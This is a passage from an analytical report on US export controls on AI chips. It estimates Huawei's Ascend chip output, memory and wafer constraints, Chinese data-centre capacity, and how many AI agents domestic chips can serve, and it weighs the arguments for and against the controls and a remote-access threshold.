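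Epoch AI also assumes that a B300, which reads memory at 8 terabytes per second, costs about $40,000. A dollar therefore buys the same memory bandwidth from either company, but it buys 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic from Nvidia.

### Making the processors

SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes most of the 950's processors. It has no extreme ultraviolet machines, so it prints the finest layers in several passes on older equipment, which takes longer and introduces more errors. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own extreme ultraviolet machines until after 2030.

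Errors explain why the 950 has a smaller processor than its predecessor. The 910C uses two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 two of about 400. A single defect can ruin a die, so the share of working dies falls exponentially with area:

yield = e^(−defects per square centimetre × die area)

At a hypothetical but plausible rate of 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26% of the larger dies and 45% of the smaller ones would work. A wafer also fits more of the smaller dies, so it would yield about 79 working small dies, compared with 28 working large ones.

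At that rate, Huawei would need about 25,000 wafers to make a million 950 chips, or about 2,100 a month for a year. The true number is higher, because the dies at a wafer's edge are incomplete and some chips fail during packaging. SMIC has little slack, since its older 7-nanometre line runs at more than 93% of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware.

Earlier Ascend chips avoided this limit because they were only partly made in China. According to SemiAnalysis, TSMC made most of the processors for the 910B and 910C, and Huawei obtained them through another company, Sophgo, despite US sanctions. The memory came from South Korea.

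### The shortage of memory

Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the United States restricted their sale in December 2024. That is enough for one to two million Ascend chips, and Epoch AI expects the stock to run out in 2026.

CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only starting to replace them. It used about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished accelerator, so much of this year's increase won't add to accelerator output until next year. XMC, a smaller company, makes about a tenth as much.

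Epoch AI's central estimate of Huawei's 2026 production shows how far the company depends on other memory:

| Chip | Source of memory | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Old Samsung stock and smuggled HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Half of the 1.5 million chips are therefore 950PRs, the slowest kind for decode. Epoch AI infers from a photograph that these don't use HBM, because the memory sits too far from the processor. Shan and Patel treat the memory as HBM, as does the chip's monitoring software. Its bandwidth, 1.6 terabytes per second, matters more than what it is called.

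Huawei's total production has the arithmetic capacity of 880,000 H100s and the memory bandwidth, which is more relevant to agents, of about 1.15 million. Nvidia's 2026 production equals 23 million H100s by arithmetic and about 21 million by bandwidth. Huawei's share is therefore under 4% by arithmetic and about 5% by bandwidth.

### Why estimates of output differ

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips Huawei can ship this year provide about 1/25 of the computing power Nvidia produces. In the same model, if Huawei used only Chinese HBM and left out the 950PR, which has slower memory, its 240,000 chips would provide about 1/200 of Nvidia's total.

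The Council on Foreign Relations considers a higher number, two million Huawei chips, but still estimates their computing power at about 4% of Nvidia's. That percentage is close to Epoch AI's despite the larger number of chips, so the comparison depends heavily on the assumed mix of chip models and on Nvidia's output. Estimates for 2025 are close, at 800,000 and 812,000 Huawei chips.

Other Chinese designers add to the national total, but they compete with Huawei for memory. Epoch AI assumes Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028.

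Customers already want more AI chips than Huawei can supply. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company has postponed selling them abroad for this reason. After releasing its Kimi K3 model, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers to save computing capacity for existing ones.

### A large Chinese data centre seen from above

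Production estimates don't show where the chips go. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026, for Epoch AI) examined one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. It concluded that the site had about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest US site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

They started with satellite images. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units on a roof show roughly how much computing a building can support. One of the site's three zones had too few cooling towers for AI servers, so they left it out. The other two had four finished buildings with room for 286 megawatts of equipment.

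Three of the buildings appeared to be in use. The images showed vapour rising above a cooling tower at one, and coloured smears showed that fans were turning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the equipment running there at 170 megawatts, after accounting for reports that about a quarter of the racks in the area are empty.

Cottier and Bye estimated which chips the buildings contain by matching the buildings' opening dates with Huawei's estimated sales four months earlier. This gave about 105,000 of the 910C and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed this.

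Given that range, the true share could be from about 3% to 12%. The US site is also growing. By late November, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) listed it at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which lowers the central estimate of Horinger's share to 5.5%.

The gap is probably a little smaller for agents. Horinger's 910Cs have about as much total memory bandwidth as 100,000 H100s. If Colossus 2 used mostly Blackwell chips at the time of the study, Horinger had about 9% as much memory bandwidth as Colossus 2. By the formula used for H200s, Horinger's 910Cs could run about 400,000 agents with 119,000-token histories at 37 tokens per second.

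### Can electricity make up for inefficient chips?

China has more power to spare than the United States. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds et al., 2026) rates China as the leader in energy but behind the US and its allies in semiconductors. NineTwoThree reports that China added 434 gigawatts of wind and solar power in 2025, while the United States added 53 gigawatts of large-scale generation and storage. The two figures cover different categories, and solar panels produce nothing at night, but the gap is still very large.

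The energy a server uses per token is its power divided by the tokens it produces per second. The table compares eight 910Cs with eight B200s running the 70-gigabyte model for agents that each have a 16,000-token context and generate 50 tokens per second. Each chip's power is an equal share of the power of its CloudMatrix384 or GB200 rack, excluding building cooling. The comparison is based on both chips reaching their full memory bandwidth.

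| | Eight Ascend 910Cs | Eight Nvidia B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 11.5 kW | 14.4 kW |
| Agents | 168 | 461 |
| Energy per token | 1.4 joules | 0.6 joules |
| Energy per million tokens | 0.38 kWh | 0.17 kWh |

The Chinese chips use a little over twice as much energy. At an illustrative price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a million tokens would cost 3 cents instead of 1.4. The 1.6-cent difference hardly matters when DeepSeek charges $3.48 for a million tokens from V4-Pro.

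Software can change energy use by almost as much. Shan and colleagues found that better code raised the B200's output with V4-Pro from 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt in about six weeks. Newer Huawei chips may not be much more efficient than the 910C. Epoch AI's projection for the next building at Horinger implies about 1.8 kilowatts per 950DT, and at that power the chip would use roughly as much energy per terabyte read as the 910C.

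China could easily power all the chips that Huawei makes. If each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, as at Horinger, 1.5 million chips would need about 2.3 gigawatts. That is about 3% of the output of the wind and solar plants that China added in 2025, assuming those plants produce a sixth of their maximum on average.

But for now, memory limits how many chips China can make, however much electricity it has. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai has begun powering up a one-gigawatt data centre built entirely on domestic chips. If each chip used as much power as those at Horinger, filling the centre would take about 670,000 chips, almost half of Huawei's production for the year. Cheap power does let China keep using inefficient chips, including ones that a US operator might scrap to free electricity for better ones.

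### Which agents domestic chips can serve

How far Chinese chips fall short depends on how fast the agents need to be. The table shows how many chips it would take to run 1,000 agents on the 70-gigabyte model, each with a 16,000-token context, assuming eight-chip servers and no delays between chips.

| Tokens per second per agent | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia H200 | Nvidia B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 32 | 24 | 16 |
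| 200 | 240 | 176 | 88 |
| 400 | 2,672 | 800 | 240 |

An operator needs twice as many 950DTs as B200s at 36 tokens per second, and eleven times as many at 400. The gap widens because, at 400, the Chinese server spends almost all its time reading the weights and has room for only three agents. With realistic delays between chips, the server might not reach 400.

Chinese-made chips are therefore good enough for background agents, such as those that test software overnight or summarise documents. They can also run interactive coding agents if the model is sparse and fairly small, as DeepSeek's live service shows. A hacking campaign like Vapor Panda's would use a negligible share of Huawei's chip production.

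Chinese-made chips could also run large numbers of agents. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 320,000 950DTs in 2026. If these are the 96-gigabyte version, which Epoch AI expects to ship, they could run about 1.4 million agents with 119,000-token histories at 42 tokens per second. Models with compressed caches would allow several times more. But agents would have to share these chips with chatbots, research and training.

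It is less clear how well Chinese chips can run the largest models at interactive speeds, because DeepSeek's December figures cover only its small model, V4.1 Flash. V4-Pro uses nearly four times as many parameters per token as V4-Flash. If V4.1 Flash is the same size as V4-Flash, and speed falls in proportion to the parameters used per token, V4-Pro would generate about 37 tokens per second on the same chip setup. That is fast enough for ordinary use but about a twentieth of the 750 tokens per second that Cerebras reports for GPT-5.6 Sol.

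## Have the export controls achieved their aims?

The controls have helped keep most of the world's AI computing in the United States, but Chinese developers still match the best US models within about four to seven months. China seems to be short of chips for running models. It is hard to say how much of that shortage the controls caused, because US companies are short of chips too, and Beijing has held back large numbers of chips Washington had approved.

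### Aims that can conflict

In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the US think tank IST, Tang and Tran (2026) say that the US government has yet to settle what the controls should achieve or how to measure success. The aim could be to cap China's capability, slow its progress, or merely influence how it develops. In his paper for CSIS, Harithas complains that without measures of success, analysts alternately praise and condemn the controls.

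Four aims recur in the debate: slowing the training of leading Chinese models, limiting how many agents and chatbots China can run, denying chips to its armed forces, and preserving the lead of US companies. Evidence about one aim often has little bearing on the others. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the best US models on some tests in July 2026, but Moonshot soon did not have enough GPUs to serve everyone who wanted to use the model.

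The aims can also conflict. Selling H200s to China protects Nvidia's position there, but it gives the Chinese rivals of OpenAI and Anthropic more chips for training.

### Shares of the world's AI computing

Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The US lead is growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the US share of new capacity reached 78% in the first half of 2026.

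China's share depends on what researchers count. The table combines figures from these two sources with figures from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, an older Epoch AI list of GPU clusters, and a rough calculation of memory bandwidth.

| What is counted | China's share |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic performance, chips acquired since 2022 | about 10% |
| Power the chips draw | about 11% |
| Performance of GPU clusters, May 2025 | 15% |
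| Number of chips | 18% |
| Memory bandwidth | 16–20% |

Based on the estimates in earlier sections, the chips in China have about as much total memory bandwidth as four million H100s, largely because of the H20. All the chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 have about as much as 20 to 25 million H100s, which puts China's share at roughly 16 to 20%. China is therefore less far behind for running agents than the usual figure of 10% implies.

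Counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would add about five percentage points to the 10%. Smuggling makes less difference. Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its estimates of who owns the world's accelerators, and doubts that China has smuggled in the millions it would need to close much of the gap.

The sevenfold US lead is national, so it doesn't mean that each US developer has seven times as many chips as its Chinese rival. Epoch AI finds that most AI computing probably doesn't go to the leading developers. China could narrow the gap for a single company by concentrating its chips in that company, and Harithas thinks Washington should watch for this.

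### The gap between the best models

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, every leading model from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, scored 144.6 when it came out in December 2025. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score in April, seven and a half months earlier. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that the lag changes if one compares a model with the US model scoring just below it instead of just above. For DeepSeek-V3.2, that is a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from March, which gives a lag of eight months. The margin of error in DeepSeek's score matters more, since it allows a lag of anywhere from just under five months to about ten.

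The gap has since shrunk when measured in months. Epoch AI reports that from January 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. This is a fair guide to the Chinese gap, because most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. But the average difference in score was 8 points, only slightly less than the 9 points between DeepSeek-V3.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro in December. If the two figures are comparable, Chinese models did not catch up much in ability, and the gap in months shrank mostly because US models were taking less time than before to gain the same number of points.

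Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concludes that the performance gap between US and Chinese models "has effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026 (quoted in Business Today, 2026). The report counts 50 leading models from the United States and 30 from China (cited in Caixin Global, 2026). DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 6% below Gemini 3 Pro on Epoch AI's index, but even a small percentage gap can represent months of work.

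None of these measures shows whether the controls slowed China down, because the comparisons begin after October 2022, when the first controls took effect. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) covers earlier years, using Epoch AI's data on the computing used to train models. From 2019 to 2021, Chinese developers were on course to match or overtake US ones. Since late 2021, US training computing has grown fivefold a year and Chinese only threefold. Anthropic credits the controls, but the slowdown began almost a year before they took effect, so they may have prolonged it but cannot have started it.

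A slowdown in Chinese model releases may soon give a clearer sign of whether the controls are working. In November, Caixin's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026) reported that Chinese developers were updating their models more slowly and looking for growth in the software around those models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected in November, may slip to 2027, and that Moonshot may release a major model only once a year rather than every six months. Both delays are forecasts, and new limits on training with the output of US models could also cause them.

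### Signs of scarce capacity in China

Moonshot paused new subscriptions two days after demand for Kimi K3 surged. "Our GPUs are feeling it," the company wrote (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). Many users also found K3 noticeably slower than the top US models, though a model with 2.8 trillion parameters might be slow on any hardware.

Its successor, K3.1 Pro, brought new complaints in October. Some subscribers who paid 199 yuan (about $30) a month nearly reached their usage limit after a few complex tasks. *KIMI之殇* (01Founder, 2026) describes a small test in which a developer sent 49 requests from two accounts on the 699-yuan plan. In the test, the old version of the plan provided 1.94 times as much use as the new one, which is consistent with the complaints.

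In November DeepSeek's free users began to hit daily limits, some after less than two hours. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026) reports that the company also cut the maximum input length to about 40,000 characters and stopped supporting long conversations after a period of inactivity. DeepSeek's notices mentioned busy servers, but the company gave no public explanation. It may also be preparing to sell subscriptions.

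Prices are a poor guide to scarcity because they have moved both ways. DeepSeek cut the price of its V4 models by 75% in May, then added a peak-hour surcharge in June. Even at peak hours, V4-Pro cost $1.77 per million output tokens (Jiang, 2026, *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*), about half its April price. Moonshot cut its price for developers by about a third with K3.1 Pro, even as subscribers complained about tighter limits. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026) reports cuts of up to 99% at Chinese developers over six months. Some other developers reportedly raised prices in August, which *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization* (Chen, 2026) attributes to a search for better returns.

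Demand has also grown faster than almost any supplier could meet. Chinese AI use reached about 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, nearly four times the level of December 2025, according to 01Founder. In the week to 15 November, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash handled more tokens than any other model on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models. DeepSeek would probably have had to ration access for some users even if it could buy chips freely.

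### Are US companies short of chips too?

Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) describes a general shortage of AI chips. CNAS found that the shortage limits US companies' growth, and OpenAI may ration its fast mode. Usage limits at DeepSeek are therefore weak evidence that the controls work.

Chip prices are better evidence. A worldwide shortage would raise them everywhere, but buyers in mainland China pay far more than others. The high price of H200 servers there is weak evidence of the effect of US controls, because by October the main barrier to importing them was Chinese government policy. Blackwell servers are a clearer case, since the US bans their sale to China and buyers there pay about $3 million per server.

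Chinese developers have also said the controls hurt them. Anthropic's comment quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who called the embargo on advanced chips the company's main constraint. He estimated that Chinese companies might need up to four times as much computing as US ones to get the same result, but he attributed this to less efficient training and use of data rather than to the chips.

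### Have the controls denied chips to the armed forces?

The controls have not stopped the PLA from seeking restricted chips, as the tenders for A100s and H100s show. Tang and Tran consider it very difficult to verify who uses a chip inside China. A buyer can redirect it after import, a shell company can hide the real user, and many companies serve both civilian and military customers.

The problem is worse because a military laboratory may need few chips. The 16 H100s that one PLA laboratory wanted are about 1/40,000 of Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled chips. Even if the controls had stopped 99% of those chips, the rest could have supplied hundreds of such laboratories.

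The controls may do more to limit the PLA in a war, when it might want to run a million agents on commercial chips. They also raise its costs and push it towards domestic hardware. Public evidence can't show how much these effects matter.

### Have US companies kept their lead?

US model developers are well ahead in revenue. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But this lead has not protected US companies from price competition. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided in August to cut GPT-5.6 Luna's price by 80% and Terra's by 20%, and that Anthropic dropped a plan to raise the price of Sonnet 5.

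US chip designers have fared worse in China, where Nvidia no longer ships chips that need a licence. If the aim was to keep Chinese companies dependent on US hardware, the policy is failing, though Beijing is as responsible for that as Washington.

### The case for controls

Supporters argue first that the world's supply of chips is limited, so each chip China cannot buy is available to someone else. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the January rule would let China buy just under one million H200s. The high-bandwidth memory in a million H200s is enough for about 730,000 B200s, so the sales could deprive US buyers of a lot of capacity even though the H200 is an older chip. If the stockpile in Hong Kong really holds 600,000 H200s, it contains enough memory for 440,000 B200s, and neither country is using it.

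Their second argument is that the gap widens with each generation of chips. In early 2025, Rhodium Group reported that BIS officials expected Chinese developers to fall behind as Nvidia's Blackwell chips spread through US data centres. The hardware gap has since grown as predicted. Nvidia's Rubin reads memory four times as fast as the H200, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei gets no foreign memory. But the gap between models, measured in months, had not widened by May 2026. This is not a fair test of the argument, because Chinese companies could rent Blackwell chips abroad until November.

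Janet Egan, who co-wrote a CNAS report on the H200 decision, told TIME that limited access to advanced chips "has been the primary constraint on China's AI progress". Anthropic made a similar case in 2025 and predicted that by 2027 training could cost ten times as much on older, permitted chips as on current ones.

Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and buys accelerators in a market where fewer buyers would mean lower prices. Its later disclosures also weaken part of its argument, because its 2025 comment treats computing as the key to better models, whereas Kaplan now gives more of the credit to algorithms. Research still needs a lot of computing, so this weakens the case for limiting the size of a single training run more than the case for limiting the total number of chips.

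### The case against controls

Nvidia has the opposite interest, because it profits from every chip it is allowed to sell. Testifying to the Senate Banking Committee, Huang argued that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology. He added that the United States should get the best chips first and have access to more of them than any other country, which leaves room to sell China older ones. The senators were sceptical. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of "boosting the profits of his company by putting America's national security at risk" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

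Lost revenue is a weak argument against the controls while chips are scarce. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in its last reported quarter came to about 2% of its data centre revenue, and it could probably have used the same memory in products for other customers. Nvidia does lose revenue when the controls block sales of chips it has already made and only China wants, as with the H20 in 2025. Its losses would also grow if demand elsewhere fell.

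A more serious objection is that the controls give Huawei a protected market. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, which can spend the income on developing better chips. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank that supports tighter controls, replies that Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand, and that the Chinese government would create demand for them anyway. Huawei has postponed foreign sales, which supports the first point. For the next year or two, extra orders can add little to Huawei's output, because it is limited by the supply of memory. Over a longer period, guaranteed customers could help Chinese memory makers pay for new factories, a possibility the institute does not address in its reply. Rhodium Group suggests that the US government already accepts greater Chinese self-reliance as a downside of the policy.

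The controls burden other countries too, for example through new licence requirements and suspended loans in Southeast Asia. Tighter checks on who rents computing also affect researchers and start-ups with no connection to China.

### Beijing's response

On 17 November, the day after the United States announced the remote access rule, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls and interfering in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. The ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to the state-run Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion* (2026). Neither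 ministry named a specific countermeasure.

Most of this language was familiar. In June the commerce ministry had made the same accusation about an earlier US step, but only urged Washington to correct its "erroneous practices" (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026). The explicit threat of countermeasures in November was stronger. It came days before a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026), so Beijing may have wanted something to bargain with.

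China can retaliate against the controls. It holds about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, and more than 5% of the equipment and materials that US chipmakers buy originate there, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). A long conflict over chips would probably hurt China more, since Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. But a cut in rare earth exports could hurt US companies quickly, and that risk is a drawback of the controls.

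### What would have happened without the controls?

China's drive for self-sufficiency began before the 2022 controls, and Huawei launched its Ascend chips in 2019. This weakens the critics' claim that the controls created a Chinese rival to Nvidia, and it suggests that lifting them would not make the rival go away. The controls may still have helped Huawei by bringing it customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Earlier US measures may also have encouraged China's drive for self-sufficiency, since Washington restricted Huawei's use of Google's Android in 2019.

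Beijing's refusal in 2026 of chips approved for export complicates the arguments of both supporters and critics of the controls. The chips inside China have the arithmetic capacity of about 2.1 million H100s, so admitting the 600,000 H200s reported in Hong Kong would have raised the total by more than a quarter. Supporters therefore can't credit the controls with the whole shortage. But critics who want to win back the Chinese market have to explain why Beijing would let Nvidia return. Tang and Tran found no sign that H200 sales had altered China's push for domestic hardware. They think Beijing may use permitted imports as a temporary bridge, and they cite reports that it approves some purchases only if the buyer also buys Chinese chips. Critics can answer that years of changing US rules taught Beijing not to rely on American suppliers. That is plausible, but there is no way to test how Beijing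 would have acted under a steadier US policy.

A rough calculation suggests how much the controls could slow Chinese research. If China would have bought a fifth of the world's accelerators without controls, a share chosen only for illustration, it would have about four million H100-equivalents instead of 2.1 million. Under the formula for research progress used earlier, and with equally good researchers, the smaller number would slow progress to about 75% of what it would have been without controls. After four years, China would be about a year behind where it would otherwise have been.

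That delay is longer than the measured gap between Chinese and US models. Including the million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad shortens it to about five months, close to the measured gap. The match may be a coincidence, because the formula describes research within a company, and Chinese developers also learn from methods that US companies publish. Even so, the calculation suggests that renting offset much of the computing power lost to the controls, and that the remote access rule could matter more than any earlier change.

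### Do controls on training also limit agents?

Training and agents compete for the same chips. An industry insider told Yicai that DeepSeek may have to weigh training against its paid and free services.

Training a leading model takes a large but limited number of chips. The run of 10²⁶ operations discussed earlier would occupy about 1.4% of the capacity inside China for 100 days. Research before the run needs far more computing, but a company can decide how much to set aside for it. The number of chips needed for agents grows with the number of customers. A developer that wants to keep up with US rivals can reserve chips for training and ration users' access, which is consistent with what Moonshot and DeepSeek did in 2026. Limits on chip sales may therefore restrict agents more than training, even though training was the main target.

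The remote access rule has the opposite effect, since its threshold restricts training much more than agents.

### Would a bandwidth threshold work better?

BIS could base the remote access threshold on memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic performance. The table compares the present limit with a hypothetical limit of 2,500 terabytes per second, which would allow almost the same number of H100s.

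| Chip | Chips allowed at 12 million TPP | Chips allowed at 2,500 TB/s |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 5,068 | 625 |
| H100 | 758 | 746 |
| H200 | 758 | 521 |
| B200 | 333 | 313 |

The new unit would treat chips more consistently. It would close the gap for the H20, if BIS also extended the rule to that chip, and would no longer count an H200 as equal to an H100. But a data centre at the limit could still run about 20,000 agents, as under the present rule. To reduce that to 1,000, BIS would have to lower the limit to about 125 terabytes per second, or 37 H100s. Five ordinary servers would exceed this limit, so many harmless customers would need a licence.

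Chips with on-chip memory would cause another problem. A single Cerebras wafer reads its SRAM at 21,000 terabytes per second, more than eight times the hypothetical limit, but it can't hold the 70-gigabyte model from the earlier examples. If BIS counted SRAM, it would ban hardware that can serve very few agents, but if it left SRAM out, as the January rule does, a buyer could assemble enough of these chips to run very fast agents without coming near the limit. To write a workable rule, BIS would probably have to consider memory capacity as well as bandwidth, which would make the rule harder to write and enforce.

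Members of IST's working group discussed a simpler alternative, a "tiered cloud", in which providers would apply strict checks to customers of Blackwell-class systems and allow freer access to older chips. The members considered this quite feasible for data centres abroad. It would place little burden on ordinary customers, but it wouldn't limit agents much, since the older H200 can generate text for a single agent about 60% as fast as a B200.

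Whatever unit the threshold uses, customers can spread their work over several sites. Some members of the group estimated that if a sensitive job could run on ten separate clusters, the threshold might have to be ten times lower. For the present rule, that would mean about 76 H100s, or fewer than ten servers. Cloud companies would have to compare payments, identities and patterns of use across many small accounts to find those working together. Agents are easier to divide among sites than a training run, so a rule that seriously limited them would require much more surveillance of lawful customers.
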